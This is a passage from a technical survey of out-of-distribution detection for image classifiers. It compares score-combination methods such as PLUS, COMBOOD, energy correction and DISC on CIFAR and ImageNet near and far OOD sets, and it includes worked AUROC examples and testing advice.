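The linear score that Lee and Kang fitted on OOD images learned to recognise particular datasets, and so did a fused detector with far fewer inputs (13 measurements of each image). On CIFAR-100, the detector reached 85.2% when the fitting included images from the OOD dataset used for testing. With that dataset withheld, it fell to 80.4%, slightly below the 80.8% of a simple score that needs no fitting. On ImageNet the drop was smaller, from 92.1% to 90.2%.

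They explain the loss geometrically. Let Δ be the shift from the average ID image to the average image of an OOD set, measured relative to the usual variation. Let θ be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD sets. For a linear detector, the separation lost by withholding the set is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

A set with a shift of length 2 loses 0.2 if cos θ is 0.9, but 1.2 if cos θ is 0.4. The average cosine was 0.42 when the measurements included information about which known classes an image resembled, and 0.91 when they left it out. So even in feature space, OOD sets can lie in quite different directions from the ID data, and a single distance does not measure direction.

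Energy and ViM aren't fitted to OOD images in this way, so their reversal can't come from learning to recognise a dataset. For detectors that do train on OOD images, the choice of those images can produce a reversal by itself.

Outlier Exposure is a likely example in the OpenOOD results. It trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when shown unfamiliar images. For ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues took these images from the other 800 ImageNet classes. Compared with the softmax baseline under ordinary training, the method raised the near AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered the far AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. Both changes are large compared with the spread between runs. They also fit Zhang and colleagues' general finding that OOD training images help mainly when the test images resemble them.

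### What a cleaner test would vary

A cleaner test would vary subject and style separately. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it could use photographs and drawings of leopards and oranges. Switching from leopard photographs to orange photographs changes only the subject, while switching to leopard drawings changes only the style. The test would also need drawings of cats and dogs, which the detector should accept because both are CIFAR-10 classes.

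The Semantic Shift Benchmark already varies distance for ImageNet, since its easy and hard splits lie at different distances from the known classes in the class tree. Researchers would first have to clean both splits by hand, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 53% of the easy images they sampled and 42% of the hard ones. To vary style, researchers could apply the same corruptions, such as blur and noise, to images of known and unknown classes at matching strengths.

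Each comparison should use the same trained network, ID photographs and image processing. Researchers should also set the distance labels before running any detector and withhold entire datasets from any score that learns from OOD images. Repeating the test on newly trained networks would show how much the ranking of scores varies by chance. Researchers should report each combination of meaning and style separately, because an average could hide a reversal in the ranking.

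If reconstruction scores outperformed energy scores only when the test images changed from photographs to drawings, the reversal would be an effect of style. Semantic distance would be a much better explanation if the reversal occurred between photographs of leopards and photographs of oranges.

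## Can one detector handle both near and far inputs?

A single detector can do well on both near and far images, but simply adding two scores may make it worse on near ones. In the two-number model, each image has a class evidence u and a residual r, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Changing the score from −u to −u + r widens the gap between near and ID images from 1.5 to 1.8, but the score now includes the random variation in both numbers, so its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.41. Because the gap grows by only 20% while the standard deviation grows by 41%, the near AUROC falls from 85.6% to 81.6%. For far images, the gap triples from 2 to 6, and the AUROC rises from 92.1% to 99.9%.

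A smaller weight on the residual avoids most of the loss. For the score −u + wr, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ((g_u + w g_r) / √(2 + 2w²))

where g_u and g_r are a group's gaps in evidence and residual.

| Weight w | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.45 | 85.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 99.9% |

Any weight up to about 0.42 beats the evidence alone on both groups. At 0.45, performance on each group is only about 0.6 points below what the best weight for that group achieves. One score can therefore be nearly optimal for both groups in this model, but we could find the weight only because we knew the gaps. People using a real detector usually have no OOD images to measure the gaps with.

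### Putting scores on a common scale

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds the nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis distance without weighting either. The distance is computed from the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer, such as a layer of ReLUs. On CIFAR-10, the sum did better than the nearest-neighbour score alone on both near images (91.1% against 90.6%) and far ones (94.6% against 93.0%).

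On CIFAR-100, the sum raised the far AUROC from 82.4% to 85.9% but lowered the near AUROC from 80.2% to 78.8%. The Mahalanobis part alone reached only 70.8% on near images, so it probably added mostly noise there. The far gain came entirely from SVHN and Textures, while the AUROC fell on MNIST and Places365.

If two scores are added without weights, and one varies by 10 units among ID images while the other varies by 1, the first dominates the sum. The usual remedy is to subtract each score's ID average and divide by its standard deviation, but *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't correct for distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. It instead converts each score to a p-value, which is the share of ID images that look at least as unusual as the test image. If 20 of 1,000 ID images do, the p-value is 0.02. It then combines the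 p-values of 14 scores and corrects for the overlap between them.

This method needs only ID data, but it can't determine which scores should get more weight. In the two-number model, u and r already vary equally among ID images, and weighting them equally still lowers performance on near images by four points.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to several scores, so that the detector can flag an unusual combination even if each score looks ordinary. They tested it on five kinds of change: new classes, images altered to fool a classifier, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur, and photographs containing objects from two known classes. The performance of single scores varied widely across these changes. On a vision transformer, one version of Mahalanobis distance reached 96% on corrupted images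 but only 26% on the two-class photographs.

One version of the mixture averaged 83.9% on the transformer, where the best single score averaged 77.6%, and 73.9% on a ResNet-50, where the best single score averaged 71.9%. On new classes, however, it trailed the best single score by 2.4 points on the transformer and 1.1 points on the ResNet-50.

### A second score for near images

Another option is to design the second score specifically for near images. Shin and Kim start from their claim that near images activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class much as ID images do. A general measure of unusualness would therefore find little wrong with a wolf classified as a dog, but the wolf might activate the dog directions in proportions that are rare among dogs. Their method, PLUS, measures such differences:

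1. Scale all feature vectors to length 1 and train a sparse autoencoder on those of the training images. This network rebuilds each vector by adding up multiples of at most 32 directions, chosen from a learned set of 6,144.
2. For each class, select the 16 directions that its training images activate most strongly on average. They span a 16-dimensional subspace.
3. Within that subspace, compute the average μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the class's training images.
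4. Project a new image's features onto the subspace of its predicted class c, which gives 16 coordinates v. The score is the whitened distance

d(x) = (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

"Whitened" means scaled by the usual variation, as in the Mahalanobis distance, but here each class has its own covariance matrix. Unlike ViM's residual, the distance excludes everything outside its subspace.

Shin and Kim combined this distance with an existing detector by standardising both scores on correctly classified ID images, then adding half the standardised distance to the detector's standardised score. They fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance and used it for all 18 detectors and seven ImageNet networks.

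The near AUROC rose in all 126 combinations of detector and network. The far AUROC, counted separately for each of the three OOD sets, rose in 321 of 378 cases. No drop exceeded 1.8 points, and 38 of the 57 cases without an improvement were on Textures. The next table gives the near AUROC followed by the far AUROC for some of the detectors.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with PLUS | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with PLUS |
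|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 80.7 / 93.0 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 73.3 / 85.9 |
| ViM | 72.0 / 92.6 | 77.4 / 94.8 | 77.0 / 92.9 | 79.9 / 93.2 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 81.3 / 95.6 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 70.5 / 72.2 |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | 74.7 / 95.1 | 78.2 / 95.5 | 79.9 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 92.3 |

PLUS is less uniformly useful than the count of 126 improvements suggests. ASH gains 17 points on the transformer, but ASH alone is close to chance there, so almost any reasonable second score would help. The length-normalised Mahalanobis score is already strong on that network, and PLUS raises it by 1.2 points on near images but lowers it by 1.0 on far ones. On the ResNet-50, PLUS improves energy and ViM on both near and far images, but energy still leads on near images and ViM on far ones.

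Shin and Kim explain the drops on Textures by saying that close-ups of patterns have no objects or scene structure, so they differ little within the predicted class's subspace. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that far images mostly fail to activate those directions.

### Where the gain comes from

Shin and Kim changed the parts of PLUS one at a time to find out which ones matter, using length-normalised Mahalanobis as the other score. On the ResNet-50, that score alone had an AUROC of 74.7% on near inputs. Adding the distance in a random 16-dimensional subspace gave 74.5%, while using the directions most active in each class instead gave 78.2%. The improvement therefore depends on the choice of directions.

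The separate covariance matrices matter too. When all classes shared one covariance matrix, the ResNet-50 reached only 74.8%, although the two transformers, ViT and Swin, kept more than half of their gains. The sparse autoencoder seems less important. When Shin and Kim used principal component analysis to find each class's directions instead, the average over the seven networks was almost identical (79.70% against 79.73%). The autoencoder was more consistent, never falling more than 0.9 points behind the best alternative, while principal component analysis fell 1.9 points behind on one network.

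Combining any two detectors often helps, so a second set of controls replaced the PLUS distance with six existing detectors in turn. Depending on the network, PLUS raised the near AUROC by an average of 3.1 to 7.8 points, compared with 1.7 to 4.9 for the existing detectors. Length-normalised Mahalanobis was more competitive with PLUS. On MaxViT, which mixes convolutions with a transformer, PLUS was the better addition for only 9 of 17 detectors.

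Shin and Kim also added PLUS to 714 combinations of two detectors, and the near AUROC rose every time. This suggests that the distance contains information the other scores lack. A harder test would compare adding PLUS with adding a third existing detector, which might also raise the AUROC.

Shin and Kim also varied the weight from its default of 0.5, again with length-normalised Mahalanobis. The near AUROC stopped improving at about 0.5 on ViT and Swin, but kept rising on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The far AUROC usually peaked at about 0.25 and then declined. A weight of 0.25 would keep most of the near gain with a smaller loss on far images, but they kept 0.5 because changing it after seeing these results would have meant tuning on OOD data.

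Choosing the size of the autoencoder involves a similar compromise. On six of the seven networks, the best number of directions was different for near and far images. For ResNet-18, it was 24,576 for near images and 2,048 for far ones.

### Correcting a Gaussian reference

Instead of combining two finished scores, a detector can start with one and learn a correction to it. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a Gaussian distribution for each class, all with the same covariance matrix. This reference works much like Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues describe as highly effective on far images. A small neural network then learns where the Gaussians fit the features badly. For a feature vector z, the score is

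E(z) = E_G(z) + E_θ(z)

Here E_G is the energy of the Gaussian reference and E_θ is the learned correction. Both differ from the energy score computed from a classifier's logits.

A Gaussian fitted to points in the shape of a cross, for example, also covers the empty corners between the arms. The correction can raise the energy in those corners. Each training step lowers the correction at the features of real images and raises it at artificial features. The method draws these artificial features from the Gaussians, then moves them towards lower total energy with some random noise. A penalty keeps the correction small so that the Gaussians still dominate the total energy far from the data.

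Lafon and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-34. Their near sets were Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, their middle sets were scenes, and their far sets were Textures and SVHN. The results are AUROC percentages.

| ID data | Score | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussians alone | 89.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned energy alone | 90.2 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
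| CIFAR-10 | Both | 89.9 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussians alone | 75.3 | 74.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Learned energy alone | 75.7 | 73.4 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 76.3 | 74.8 | 94.6 |

Removing the Gaussians lowered performance by seven points on CIFAR-100's far sets but only slightly elsewhere. The Gaussian energy keeps rising with distance from the data, whereas a learned energy can take almost any value in regions that training never reached. The test also changed the starting point for the artificial features from the Gaussians to plain random noise, so the loss of the Gaussian energy may not explain the whole drop.

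The combination was better than either part at every distance on CIFAR-100, but always fell between the two on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on near images for CIFAR-100 was 76.3%, below that of the classifier's energy score (76.7%) and the nearest-neighbour score (78.6%), although it beat both by several points on far images. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends the approach by correcting several existing scores and combining their energies.

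### Describing the kind of shift

All these methods output a single score, from which a user can't tell whether an image is blurred or shows a new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a general limit on such scores. If different ID images can share a score, at least two other distributions of images have the same distribution of scores as the ID data. For example, suppose half the ID images at every score value are cats and half are dogs. A set with mostly cats at every value and a set with mostly dogs could both have the same distribution of scores as the ID data.

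The proof matters less in practice than it might seem to, because its alternative distributions contain the same images as the ID data in different proportions. They aren't OOD in the sense of showing unknown classes. The argument also applies to a list of scores unless the list identifies every image uniquely, but adding scores can still separate more kinds of shift.

DISC adds noise to an image at 10 or 20 levels and uses a diffusion model to remove it. At each level it records several measurements, including pixel error, perceptual difference, and changes in local structure and texture. The list of measurements shows how the reconstruction changes as noise increases. An anomaly detector fitted to lists from ID images can turn this list into one score, or a small classifier can use it to identify the kind of shift.

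With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the kinds of shift were flipped images, images with a black patch, images altered to fool a classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. The small classifier, trained on labelled examples, was 71.3% accurate with DISC, 52.9% with the best single score, and 70.8% with all ten of the other detectors' scores together. The difference between DISC and the ten combined scores is well within the spread between runs, so most of the improvement over a single score on CIFAR-10 came from using several numbers, whether or not they came from a diffusion model.

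On ImageNet, DISC reached 62.0%, compared with 33.7% for the other detectors together. The experiment used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and the energy score's average AUROC there was only 51%, so the comparison may have disadvantaged classifier-based scores.

For ordinary OOD detection, DISC was slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 82.6% against 84.2%. It could still be useful when different kinds of shift call for different responses. A system might clean up a noisy image but ask a person to label a new kind of object. DISC is slower than most detectors because it runs a diffusion model at many noise levels, and its small classifier needs examples of every kind of shift it is meant to identify.

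### Choosing a score without knowing the distance

Users rarely know how far future OOD images will be from the training data, and tuning a detector on the OOD images they have can bias it towards those images. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites earlier findings of this bias. For the same reason, Guille-Escuret and colleagues mostly avoided methods that need OOD images.

In the two-number model, tuning on far images gives a weight of 2, and tuning on near images gives 0.2. The AUROC on a mixture is the average of the near and far AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the OOD images, so a weight of 2 is better than 0.2 only if more than about 82% of those images are far. With these numbers, tuning on near images is safer, but that could change if some far images happened to have large logits.

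AUROC is also a poor guide to how many OOD images a detector will catch at a particular threshold. The next table uses the same model and allows each detector to flag 5% of ID images. "Two alarms" means running the two scores separately and flagging an image if either exceeds its threshold. To keep the total at 5%, each alarm can flag only about 2.5% of ID images.

| Detector | Near images caught | Far images caught |
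|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 44% | 64% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.45 | 44% | 97% |
| Equal sum, w = 1 | 35% | 99.5% |
| Two alarms | 36% | 99% |

Using two separate alarms reduces detection of near images almost as much as using an equally weighted sum, because the stricter thresholds miss more of them. A well-chosen weighted sum avoids that loss. But even a detector with an AUROC of about 86% misses more than half of the near images at this threshold.

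Users should compare detectors on the network they intend to use, at the false-alarm rate they can accept. The test should include near images, such as similar-looking classes photographed with the same camera, and several kinds of far images. It should exclude any dataset used for tuning. Users should report results for each dataset, with and without any added score.

When no suitable OOD images are available, length-normalised Mahalanobis is a reasonable default for ImageNet classifiers. On all seven networks in Shin and Kim's results, it was at most 3.5 points behind the best of the 18 original detectors on near images and at most 2.3 points behind on far ones. ASH is a riskier choice because its lead on the ResNet-50 doesn't carry over to transformers. Adding PLUS at a weight of 0.25 or 0.5 makes sense if near images matter more and a small loss on far ones is acceptable.

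No choice of detector makes near images as easy to detect as far ones. The highest near AUROC in these experiments, with or without PLUS, was 85%, while several detectors exceeded 95% on far images. The known objects in SSB-hard probably lower the near figures somewhat. Even so, a user who expects unknown classes that look like known ones should plan for many misses.
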